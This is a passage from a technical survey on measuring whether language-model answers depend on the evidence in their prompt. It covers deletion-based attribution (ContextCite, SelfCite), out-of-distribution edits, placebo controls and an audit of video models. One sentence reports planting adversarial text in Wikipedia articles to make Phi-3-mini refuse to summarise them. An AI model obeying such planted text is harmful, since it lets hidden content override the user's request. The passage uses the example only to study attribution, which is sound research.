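This formula doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. For an error of 0.01, it gives about 215 times a constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. But each run takes more compute than an ordinary one and requires access to the model's internals. The guarantee assumes that the model responds smoothly enough to the dials. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

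### Repeated evidence and jointly needed evidence

Even exact leave-one-out scores are misleading if the prompt gives the same information more than once, as when it contains both the press release and a newspaper report on Lores's appointment.

The opposite case is a question that needs two facts, such as "Which company did PayPal's chief executive run before?" One passage names Lores as the chief executive and another describes his career at HP. Removing either passage leaves too little evidence to support the answer.

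The table uses invented probabilities for the two cases. All scores are in log-odds so that they can be compared. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the passages, one at a time, to an empty prompt. With two copies of a fact, a copy adds 3.73 if it enters first and 0.20 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.97.

| | Two copies of one fact | Two facts, both needed |
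|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer with both passages | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With only one of them | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| With neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fall in log-odds when both go | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0.20 | 3.71 |
| Weight of each passage in a linear fit | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 1.97 | 1.97 |

Leave-one-out gives the copies almost no credit, although the answer depends on them as a pair. When both facts are needed, it credits each passage with nearly the full effect, so the two scores add up to almost twice what the passages contribute together. The linear fit and the Shapley values divide the total evenly in both columns. That is fairer, but a reader who sees two scores of 1.97 can't tell whether the model would still give the same answer if one passage were removed. Running leave-one-out as well would show whether the answer depends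 on each passage individually.

The linear fit also gets worse as the number of copies grows. Suppose any one of n copies is enough for the answer, and G is the fall when all of them are deleted. Each copy then has a Shapley value of G ÷ n, but its weight in an ideal linear fit is G ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, because a copy matters only in runs that delete all the others. With five copies, the Shapley value is G ÷ 5 and the linear weight is G ÷ 16. With 32 random runs, there is a 36% chance that no run deletes all five, in which case the fit gives every copy a weight of about zero.

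Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this weakness and advise users to check the fit's predictions on a few extra deletions before trusting the fit. They also compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values. ContextCite was better at finding the sentences whose removal lowered the answer's probability most, especially with few runs.

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) measured these interactions on real questions. Their main experiment used 200 HotpotQA questions. For each one, they picked a passage that Qwen-3 8B had probably used, usually one the model had named. Removing that passage cut accuracy from 0.585 to 0.285. Adding a second copy of it left accuracy unchanged, but leave-one-out would presumably then have scored both copies near zero.

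For 51 questions, the search had found at least two of the passages that annotators marked as support. Jain and Vedam had the model answer again with each of these passages removed alone, and then with both removed.

| Removed | Average fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| One supporting passage | 0.205 |
| The other supporting passage | 0.186 |
| Both | 0.493 |

The fall from removing both passages is 0.102 larger than the sum of the falls from removing each one alone. It is also more than twice as large as either separate fall, but most of that contrast comes from averaging across questions, so it is weaker evidence of an interaction than it appears. Within individual questions, the fall from removing both passages was on average only 0.046 larger than the fall from removing whichever one mattered more. In most cases, then, the answer depended almost entirely on one passage, and which passage that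 was varied by question.

The interaction was concentrated in a minority of questions. In seven of the questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. One of these asked about a book series. The model identified the series when either the article on *Animorphs* or the article on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* was removed, but chose a different series when both were. Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary and jointly necessary, but by the definitions in the table above they behave like copies, since either one was enough. A leave-one-out audit would have indicated that the model used neither.

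Liu and colleagues strongly recommend deleting duplicates before running leave-one-out. That works for identical text, which search systems often return, but the two articles in the book example weren't copies. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) therefore tests attribution methods with partial and near-duplicate passages, and checks whether the credit splits among them or stays with one. A more robust approach is to group the passages that could each supply the answer and remove the whole group.

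### When the model already knows the answer

The model's memory can act as another copy of the evidence, and deleting passages from the prompt doesn't remove it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) created this situation by fine-tuning three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from three passages in that collection and three from a collection not used in the fine-tuning.

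They ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on each model before and after the fine-tuning. Agreement between the passage rankings from before and after was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Scores based on the answer's log-probability also shifted down, as expected if the models needed the passages less.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure. They argue that a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact, so its rank should not change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that a low score for a known fact may surprise users but follows from what the method measures. They are right if the goal is to measure evidence dependence, because the score should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. Trinh and colleagues' objection is stronger when a system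 uses the scores to decide which passages to keep, because it could discard the only evidence a user could check. Some of the change in ranking may also come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of the facts learned, and a comparison with models trained on unrelated text would show whether it does.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which of the two collections a passage came from. No method did much better than chance, and the best result was 52%. This test seems too hard to count against the methods, because it used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context. Removing any passage should then make little difference, whichever collection it came from.

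Trinh and colleagues' criticism of the usual tests is more convincing. Measuring the fall after deleting the top passage favours leave-one-out, and predicting the effect of random deletions favours ContextCite, because each test repeats what the method computes. They therefore also measured accuracy as a share of the available gain, as Xia did. On Qwen3-32B, the three passages ranked highest by the TracLLM method recovered the whole gain on their own. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other three passages must have contained much of the same information.

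### Sources that support an answer and sources it rests on

The disagreement over known facts reflects two purposes that a citation can serve. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which gives a user who wants to check a claim a source that supports it, from contributive attribution, which shows a researcher which source caused the model to make the claim.

A cited document can support an answer without causing it, as in the "Berlin" example of Wallat and colleagues, where the model had the answer from memory. A passage can also cause a claim it doesn't support, as when the model misreads it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a stranger case of this after planting adversarial text in Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. For an article on Tupper Lake, in New York, ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who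 set himself on fire, rather than to the planted text. The attribution was apparently right, since the model refused even without the planted text. A search for supporting sentences would not have found this one, because a refusal contains no claim to support.

Wallat and colleagues say a faithful citation must have both properties, and they derive two tests that it must pass. Altering the relevant information in the document should make the model either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from another document or from memory. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, provided the answer stays the same.

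The words "or reach it in another way" matter when evidence is repeated. If a model relied on the press release but would have used the newspaper report had the press release been missing, its citation of the press release is faithful by this definition, yet leave-one-out would give the press release a score near zero. A low score may therefore mean only that the model had an alternative, though a high score is good evidence that the answer rests on the passage.

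Some systems write the answer first and then search for a matching source, so their citations can be faithful only by luck. Wallat and colleagues consider such systems unfaithful by design. Their experiment used a system that writes the citations together with the answer. Besides random and previously uncited passages, they tested documents that the model had already cited for another statement. After they added the short phrase to these documents, the model cited them in 55% of cases.

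The two kinds of attribution can also be combined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions, used ContextCite to find the sentences behind each answer, and asked the model whether those sentences alone supported it. The model's replies separated right answers from wrong ones better than when it checked against the whole context, so a lack of support from those sentences can help flag errors.

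### SelfCite: a reward for better citations

Scoring citations by deletion also makes it possible to train a model to write better ones. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, start from a model that follows each statement with the numbers of the sentences it cites. For a statement r with cited sentences E in a context C, they measure

probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

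probability hold = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

These are comprehensiveness and the negative of sufficiency, measured in log-probability. The reward is their sum, in which the full context cancels out:

reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

The example with the press release, the newspaper report and one unrelated passage shows how it behaves.

| Cited | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without the cited text | Reward |
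|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.79 |
| One report | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated passage | 0.15 | 0.90 | −1.79 |

The reward correctly ranks the unrelated passage last. But citing only one of the two reports, which would be enough for most readers, earns nothing, so the reward encourages the model to cite every copy. The reward also shrinks when the model can produce the fact without the reports. If the probability without either report were 0.85 instead of 0.15, citing both would earn only 0.06. Trinh and colleagues criticise SelfCite on this ground.

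Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates ten citations for each statement and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. To avoid this extra work for every answer, they also trained the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one with the selected citations over the one with the original citations. The training used 2,000 documents with questions and no human labels, but the starting model had already learned to cite from labelled examples.

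| Model | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite on Llama-3.1-8B, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| Starting model | 73.8 |
| With best-of-N sampling | 77.5 |
| After training | 77.9 |
| After training, with best-of-N sampling | 79.1 |

The selected citations tended to be slightly longer, and a model trained on them directly learned to cite more text rather than choose it better. Its citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5, and its average citation length across all the test sets grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the selected ones, which raised the F1 to 71.5. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 brought the problem back, with citations of 195 tokens and an F1 of 64.4.

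The reward measures how much the model relies on the cited sentences, while the F1 scores use GPT-4o's judgments of whether those sentences support each statement. The gains in F1 therefore show that the sentences the model relies on tend to support what it wrote, but they don't directly show that the new citations are more faithful.

They also don't show whether the model relies on its documents more than before. The two responses in each training pair contain the same statements and differ only in their citations, so the training doesn't favour answers taken from the text over answers from memory. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. A model could learn from SelfCite to cite the right sentence every time while still answering from memory. To train it to rely on the documents, the reward would have to act on the answer itself.

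## Why deleting text can mislead: inputs unlike the training data

ContextCite, SelfCite and the comprehensiveness score all delete text and treat the fall in the answer's probability as the effect of losing information. But deleting text can also produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data, which the model may not have learned to handle. The probability may fall because of the lost information, the unfamiliar input or both, and these methods don't separate the two causes.

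Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier that is right 76.7% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The same kind of network, trained from scratch on images edited this way, reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels were enough to classify most of the images, so most of the fall came from the edited images being unfamiliar to the original network.

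### A score that no data determined

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who uses a sentiment dictionary to train BERT to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, the researcher replaces it with a mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, and records how far the model's confidence falls. Since each input is one word long, every edited input is the same single mask token. No training example paired that input with a label, so the classifier's score for it depends largely on incidental choices, such as the random starting values of the network's weights.

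The invented numbers below are for two classifiers that differ only in those starting values.

| Invented example | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for "superb" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "positive" for the lone mask token | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Apparent importance of "superb" | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Both classifiers could give the same answer for every word in the dictionary, and the test would still measure almost no effect of "superb" on one and a large effect on the other.

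### Confident answers to nonsense

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lower a model's confidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. When they reduced a question about a passage, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

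On three tasks, the shortest inputs that preserved the model's answer averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People were less accurate with the shortened inputs. On questions about passages, their F1 score fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the shortened one.

This kind of overconfidence makes a deletion test err in the other direction, because a model can lose something essential without its score falling. In one example, a passage gives the practice sites of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. With "Broncos" deleted from the question, nobody could tell which team it was about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the test, since the deletion correctly revealed how little weight the model gave to the team's name. They add that the problem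 sometimes appears only after several words are deleted, so a test that deletes only one word would miss it in those cases.

They also searched for shortened inputs that left the model's answer unchanged, so their examples show that such inputs exist but not how often an ordinary deletion produces one.

### Whether this matters for a single trained model

Hase and colleagues themselves raise a good objection to the worry about unfamiliar inputs. For a given trained model, the output changed when the researcher changed the input, so the edit unambiguously caused the fall in its score. A model that had learned to handle such inputs might have scored differently, but it would have been a different model.

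They accept this but reply that people still misread the score. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data about a word's value as evidence. A score that depends on the random starting weights reflects something else, so they call it "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their reply seems right, and it fits the definition of evidence dependence, which excludes any part of the fall caused by the unusual gap. The objection does hold for a researcher who wants to know how a deployed system handles damaged input, such as a scanned contract with half its lines missing, because that researcher needs to measure the model's odd reaction.

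### Retraining on the edited data

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method scores every pixel in the training and test images, and the researcher replaces the highest-scoring fraction with the average colour. The researcher then trains a new network from scratch on the edited training images and measures its accuracy on the edited test images. If the method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does when random pixels are replaced. Several popular attribution methods did no better than random selection.

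ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 edited datasets and trained five networks on each. A bigger drawback for an audit is that ROAR tests these newly trained networks, not the model that produced the scores.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The existing model got worse quickly, while the retrained models got no worse until informative features were deleted. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but in their formula all 16 features also share a large noise term, which a linear model can cancel by subtracting some features from others. The existing model therefore very likely depended on the 12 uninformative features, even though a new model could manage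 without them. An auditor needs to know what the existing model uses, but ROAR measures what information is left in the data.

A retrained model can also use leftover duplicates. If every press release in the training data names the new chief executive three times and the researcher deletes one mention, the retrained model can learn to rely on the other two. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the test with increasingly large deletions, so that accuracy eventually falls when the last copy is deleted.

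Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that ROAR leaks the correct label. The positions of the gaps depend on the importance scores, so they can help the new model predict that label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found another flaw, a persistent bias related to how blurry the importance maps are.

### Teaching the model to handle gaps

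Hase and colleagues instead train the model they want to explain. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the original label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. In the dictionary example, the lone mask token would then appear in training. If 60% of the words were positive, its score would settle near 0.60 regardless of the starting weights, and the importance of "superb" would be about 0.35 for both classifiers.

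Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, on reports of clinical trials, and accuracy on FEVER rose very slightly.

The effect on comprehensiveness was much larger. The table gives the scores, in percentage points, for the best deletions a random search found.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on erased inputs |
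|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SST-2 | 56.1 | 49.0 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Clinical trial reports | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| MultiRC (questions about paragraphs) | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| FEVER | 32.5 | 18.8 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores, because it is easier to find a deletion that pushes a model's confidence to zero when the model has never learned to handle deletions. That probably explains part of the decline in the table. But the new training also rewards the model for giving the original label when most of the text is missing, even when the answer is gone. The model may therefore have learned to rely more on whatever cues remain. If so, part of the decline occurred because the model really does depend less on the evidence. The comparison can't separate these effects. An audit of the retrained model also doesn't describe the model that ordinary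 training would have produced.

Madsen and colleagues use a similar method. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask the other half, choosing a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text. They report no loss of performance for RoBERTa on 16 datasets. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model failed on two artificial reasoning tasks.

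They also checked whether the training had worked. When every word is masked, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common label. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse, so they were clearly reacting to the masks. Those trained on masked text reached the expected level. Another statistical test compares a model's internal activations on an edited text with its activations on randomly masked texts. This test can detect an unfamiliar input, but passing it doesn't prove that the input is familiar.

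Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned their models to spread probability evenly over the possible answers when given one of the shortened inputs. This hardly changed accuracy on normal inputs, but it only partly fixed the problem. The shortest questions that kept the model's answer about a passage grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and the shortest SNLI hypotheses that did so grew from 1.5 words to 2.2.

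#### Correcting the outputs instead

Retraining is often impossible, as with a commercial model that outsiders can only query. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) therefore presents MCal, which corrects a model's outputs without changing the model. In the paper, blacking out parts of a brain scan away from a tumour could shift a classifier's prediction towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. MCal applies a linear function to the classifier's output scores, fitted so that the corrected prediction for an edited input matches the original prediction for the intact one. In tests that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, it often matched or outperformed retraining. The best results required a separate correction for each deletion rate.

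The evaluation measured how closely the mix of predicted classes on edited inputs matched the mix on intact ones, so a classifier that guessed at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score. A more basic problem with using MCal to measure evidence dependence is that it trains the correction to restore the original prediction, even when the edit removes the tumour itself and a shift towards "healthy" is the right response. MCal may therefore hide some of the dependence that an auditor is looking for.

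### Comparing ways to remove a word

A researcher can also leave the model alone and look for a less disruptive edit. Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove a token:

- Delete it, so that the following tokens move up.
- Replace it with the mask token.
- Replace its vector with zeros.
- Block attention to it, so that the hidden token keeps its place but no other token can draw on it.
- Have another language model fill the gap with plausible words several times, and average the classifier's predictions over the results.

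They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from SNLI and SST-2 examples and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten training runs for each combination. They reasoned that if a removal method preserves more accuracy, the inputs it produces are less unfamiliar to the classifier. Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking attention to them preserved the most accuracy. The better of these two methods had a maximum lead over the third-best method of between 1.6 and 5.5 points, depending on the classifier and dataset. Replacing tokens with zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than using the mask token.

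Averaging over plausible replacements regularly scored more than ten points below the best method, even though it was the only method that produced natural text. Part of the gap probably comes from the experiment. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random deletions of each text for the other four methods, but used only one deletion for averaging because it was so slow. Ten deletions reveal much more of a text than one. Plausible replacements can also change the meaning. If the filler turns "a superb film" into "a dull film", the classifier should change its label, but the test counts this as a failure.

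Averaging over a language model's replacements for hidden text can also restore the evidence the test is meant to remove. For example, if a researcher hides "Enrique Lores" in the PayPal press release, a model trained on text about the appointment may fill the gap with his name.

Training models on erased inputs raised their accuracy on those inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between erasure methods. For models without this training, Hase and colleagues recommend using the mask token or blocking attention to the erased text.

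Blocking attention has since become a common substitute for deletion in language models, and some training rewards use it too. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention because deleting tokens would change the positions of the rest and require splitting the text into tokens again. The block has to be in place while the model processes the prompt, because otherwise the representations of later words may already contain information about the hidden word. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) suppresses a word after the prompt has been processed, and acknowledges this limitation. If a researcher hid "Lores" at that stage, the representation of "he" in the next sentence could still carry the name.

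### How far the problem extends to large language models

BERT and ResNet-50 were trained on fairly tidy data. The training data for large language models includes web pages with missing paragraphs, broken sentences and stray symbols, so deletions may affect them less. However, most of these models were not trained to use a mask token.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual edited film-review sentences were for Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They called an edited sentence out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. They tested one version tuned to follow general instructions and another fine-tuned for this task. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing which tokens to edit, and each figure averages over edits to 10–50%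 of the tokens.

| Edit | Out-of-distribution, general model | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Token for unknown words | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

These edits were evidently still unusual inputs for the general model, despite its exposure to messy web text. The mask token was one of the two best choices for BERT but among the worst for Gemma, so the advice from 2021 doesn't apply to Gemma. The conclusions also depended on the edit, since the edits other than rewriting produced conflicting rankings of the attribution methods for the general model.

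Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low figures for the fine-tuned model as a sign of resilience. Fine-tuning may instead have damaged the model's ability to recognise unusual text, in which case the measure would miss strange inputs. A high figure doesn't prove that the edit distorted the model's answer either, since it measures only how improbable the text was. Rewriting looks like the best option in the table, but it can't stand in for a deletion test because the other model rewrites the sentence to support a different label rather than deleting it.

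Researchers still use placeholder tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token chosen for each language model and describes this as standard for text. It warns that other replacements, such as zeros or average values, can introduce out-of-distribution signals, but the Gemma results suggest that the mask token can too.

#### When two edits give different verdicts

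The most direct recent measurement of how much the choice of edit matters is *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). They tested explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They did the same with random selections of equal size. The win rate is how often the explanation's tokens preserved the model's prediction better than the random ones, so 50% is no better than chance. These are three of the results for attention weights.

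| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, NLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, NLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on NLI, the same explanation looks excellent or worse than random depending on whether text is deleted or replaced. That 44-point gap was the largest in Basu and Chakraborty's study. On short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of cases, but the median gap was only 1.7 points. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a very odd text. Over all 28 combinations of model and task, switching the edit moved five explanations across the study's 55% minimum for positive evidence.

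Basu and Chakraborty also tried placeholder tokens on GPT-2. Attention's win rate was 13% with placeholders, compared with 60% with deletion. Both figures come from comparisons with random selections edited in the same way, a form of placebo edit, so the choice of edit still matters even with this control. Replacing text with tokens from other film reviews isn't neutral either, because those tokens can carry opinions of their own, even though they filtered out words that gave away the label.

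They found a related problem in larger models when they removed steps from the models' written reasoning. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answering commonsense questions, removing the supposedly important steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but those steps scored higher than random ones only 19% of the time. Removing almost any steps damaged the output, so the high score was little evidence that the chosen steps were important.

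Most of these measurements delete scattered words, often most of a text, whereas an audit of a RAG system usually removes whole passages. A prompt with four search results is about as ordinary as one with five, so deleting a passage probably causes much less distortion than deleting words. Cutting only "Enrique Lores" out of a sentence is riskier because it leaves broken grammar. Removing the only passage is also riskier, because the prompt still tells the model to answer from the passages below.

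Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two kinds of edit and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the result. For the press release, a researcher could delete the passage in one run and replace it with an unrelated article of the same length in another. If the probability of "Enrique Lores" falls by about the same amount both times, the lost information is the most likely cause, because the two edits disturb the prompt in different ways.

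## Placebo edits and other controls for an audit

Repeating a test with a second kind of edit helps, but a model may react to the disturbance that both edits cause. A placebo edit measures that reaction directly. The researcher applies the same operation to an equal amount of input outside the evidence, records how far the score drops, and subtracts that drop from the drop after editing the evidence.

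The model in the earlier example relies on the PayPal press release and loses 1.79 nats without it. Suppose the prompt also holds four unrelated passages, and deleting one of the same length as the press release lowers the probability of "Enrique Lores" from 0.90 to 0.80, a fall of 0.12 nats. The unrelated passage doesn't contain the answer, so losing the answer can't explain this fall, and only the remaining 1.67 nats count as dependence on the press release.

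A placebo edit has to change as much as the real edit does, because models react to how much has changed. *ChainCheck* (2026) examined 11 systems that judge whether evidence is sufficient, and all of them were sensitive to the number of edits.

Correcting for the effect of a placebo edit sometimes barely changes an audit's conclusion. In *Look at Where You Think* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B answered 37.0% of 524 questions about images correctly when a mask hid the relevant region, and 59.2% when the mask hid an equal area elsewhere. The second mask, which served as the placebo, lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with the intact images. But GPT-5-mini often changed its answer after the placebo edits in VisualFLIP, so a researcher can't assume that the correction will be small.

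A placebo is useless if the quantity being measured is already too low to fall. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) weakened parts of a model's attention to images and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. It then subtracted the fall measured with an unrelated photograph. That fall was close to zero, presumably because the unrelated photograph had never supported the answer, so the subtraction corrected almost nothing. A better check was to weaken other parts of the model's attention, including large random sets, which scored at most 0.025 compared with 0.125 for the parts under study.

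Placebos also make it easier to compare models. *MedLVR* (2026) masked the region that experts had marked in medical images and subtracted the effect of masking a random region of equal area. Masking the expert region lowered accuracy by 4.7 points more than masking the random one in a baseline model, and by 10.7 points more in the paper's own model, so the second model wasn't just more sensitive to damaged images. Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, made the same subtraction with a finer score, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one. This gap can shrink even when the model's top choice stays the same.

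### The fixed-answer audit

Jin and colleagues built their audit of video models around a placebo. One of their questions asks when "another person is fixing a doorknob", and the annotated answer is 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. The audit works as follows:

1. Feed the model the annotated interval as its answer and record the log-probability, averaged over the answer's tokens.
2. Black out the frames inside the interval (about 21, at two frames per second) and score the same answer again. The fall is the evidence drop.
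3. Black out as many frames chosen at random from the rest of the video and score the answer again. The fall, averaged over three random choices, is the placebo drop.
4. Subtract the placebo drop from the evidence drop. The paper calls this difference ψ.
5. Compute ψ for the model before and after training, and average the change over the questions that both versions answer correctly. The paper calls this average Γ.

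In symbols,

ψ = evidence drop − placebo drop

Γ = average of (ψ after training − ψ before training)

An answer counts as correct if the predicted and annotated intervals share at least half of the time they cover together.

The score for the intact video cancels out of ψ, so ψ compares the scores for two videos with equal numbers of edited frames. If every edit lowers a model's score by the same amount, its ψ is zero, however large the drop.

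The table gives the paper's figures for another question, in nats per token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same correct interval before and after training that Jin and colleagues designed to make answers depend more on the evidence. For this question, they replaced the frames with frames from another video instead of blacking them out.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence drop | 0.06 | 3.81 |
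| Placebo drop | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| ψ | −0.05 | 3.81 |

ψ changes by 3.86, and this question contributes that value to the average. Before training, losing the event mattered slightly less than losing other frames. After training, losing the event made each token of the answer about 45 times less likely on average.

A report should still list the two drops separately. A model that Jin and colleagues trained for comparison had an evidence drop of 2.44 and a placebo drop of 1.65, so most of its apparent dependence was a reaction to blacked-out frames in general. A reader could not tell this from its ψ of 0.79 alone.

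Training might also raise Γ by making a model more confident in the right answer, which gives it more confidence to lose. Supervised fine-tuning on annotated timestamps raised the average log-probability of the correct answer from −1.38 to −0.39 per token but did not raise Γ, so greater confidence alone doesn't produce a high Γ.

### How large a difference has to be

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce slightly different models. To measure the effect of the seed, Jin and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same settings but different seeds, then audited one model in each pair against the other. Any Γ between them must be due to chance. Across two pairs, the 95% intervals for Γ extended at most 0.23 nats per token from zero, or 0.31 when the edit swapped frames. They call these limits the audit's resolution and count only a larger Γ as an effect.

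The usual confidence interval isn't enough because it accounts for the choice of test videos but not for random variation between training runs. Two seeds of a model trained by reinforcement learning had Γ values of +0.04 and −0.07 on 600 further questions, and both intervals excluded zero. Someone who had trained only one seed could have reported a significant rise or a significant fall, depending on the seed.

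A resolution also applies only to the prompt used to measure it. Two seeds of a model trained to depend on the event both had a Γ of 1.62 with the training instruction, but their Γ values differed by 0.78 with a reworded instruction.

### What training for accuracy changed

Jin and colleagues audited six models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 48.0% of the test questions correctly. They trained three themselves: one by supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 annotated intervals, one by reinforcement learning that rewarded overlap with the annotated interval, and one to prefer the intact video over a corrupted copy. The other three, TimeZero, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1, are public models that other groups trained by reinforcement learning. The gains are in percentage points.

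| Model | Gain in accuracy | Γ | Gain in following moved events | Gives an interval for an all-black video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.4 | −0.09 | 7.0 | 78% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 0.00 | 8.7 | 32% |
| Preference for intact video | 8.8 | −0.03 | 5.1 | 3% |
| TimeZero | 19.8 | −0.08 | 16.2 | 97% |
| Time-R1 | 12.2 | 0.02 | 15.3 | 80% |
| VideoChat-R1 | 20.1 | 0.05 | 20.8 | Cannot decline |

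Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, but no model's Γ exceeded the resolution of 0.23. This doesn't mean the models ignored the video. When Jin and colleagues had the original model regenerate its answers, it got 54.3% right with the placebo frames blacked out and 17.0% with the event blacked out. Training for accuracy added correct answers that depended on the event about as much as the earlier ones did.

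The result rules out a large rise in dependence more firmly than a small one. Before training, ψ was between 0.18 and 0.23, so a model's dependence could have doubled and the change would still have fallen within the resolution. A doubling seems unlikely, however. The resolution comes from models with a much higher ψ, whose seeds probably vary more. The estimates for the accuracy-trained models are also all close to zero, and five of the six stayed within 0.07 of zero on the 600 further questions. Jin and colleagues did not retest the sixth, VideoChat-R1.

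#### Other sources of accuracy

Some of the accuracy gained from supervised fine-tuning came from answering without seeing anything. After fine-tuning, the model gave an interval for 78% of all-black videos, up from 12%, and its blind answers were correct for 14% of all questions, up from less than 1%. A model can learn to decline black videos without learning to use the event. The model trained to prefer intact videos almost always declined black ones, but its Γ was still near zero.

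Another part of the gain came from learning one group of annotators' habits. A second project had relabelled the intervals for 870 of the questions. The three public models beat the original by 9 to 19 points under the old labels, but under the new ones their scores ranged from 3 points below the original's to 1 point above. The typical length of an interval can account for much of such a difference. TimeLens-8B, a model trained on labels in the newer style, scored 41.7% under the old labels. Its score rose to 67.8% when Jin and colleagues kept the centre of each predicted interval and set every length to eight seconds.

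#### Following the event without needing it more

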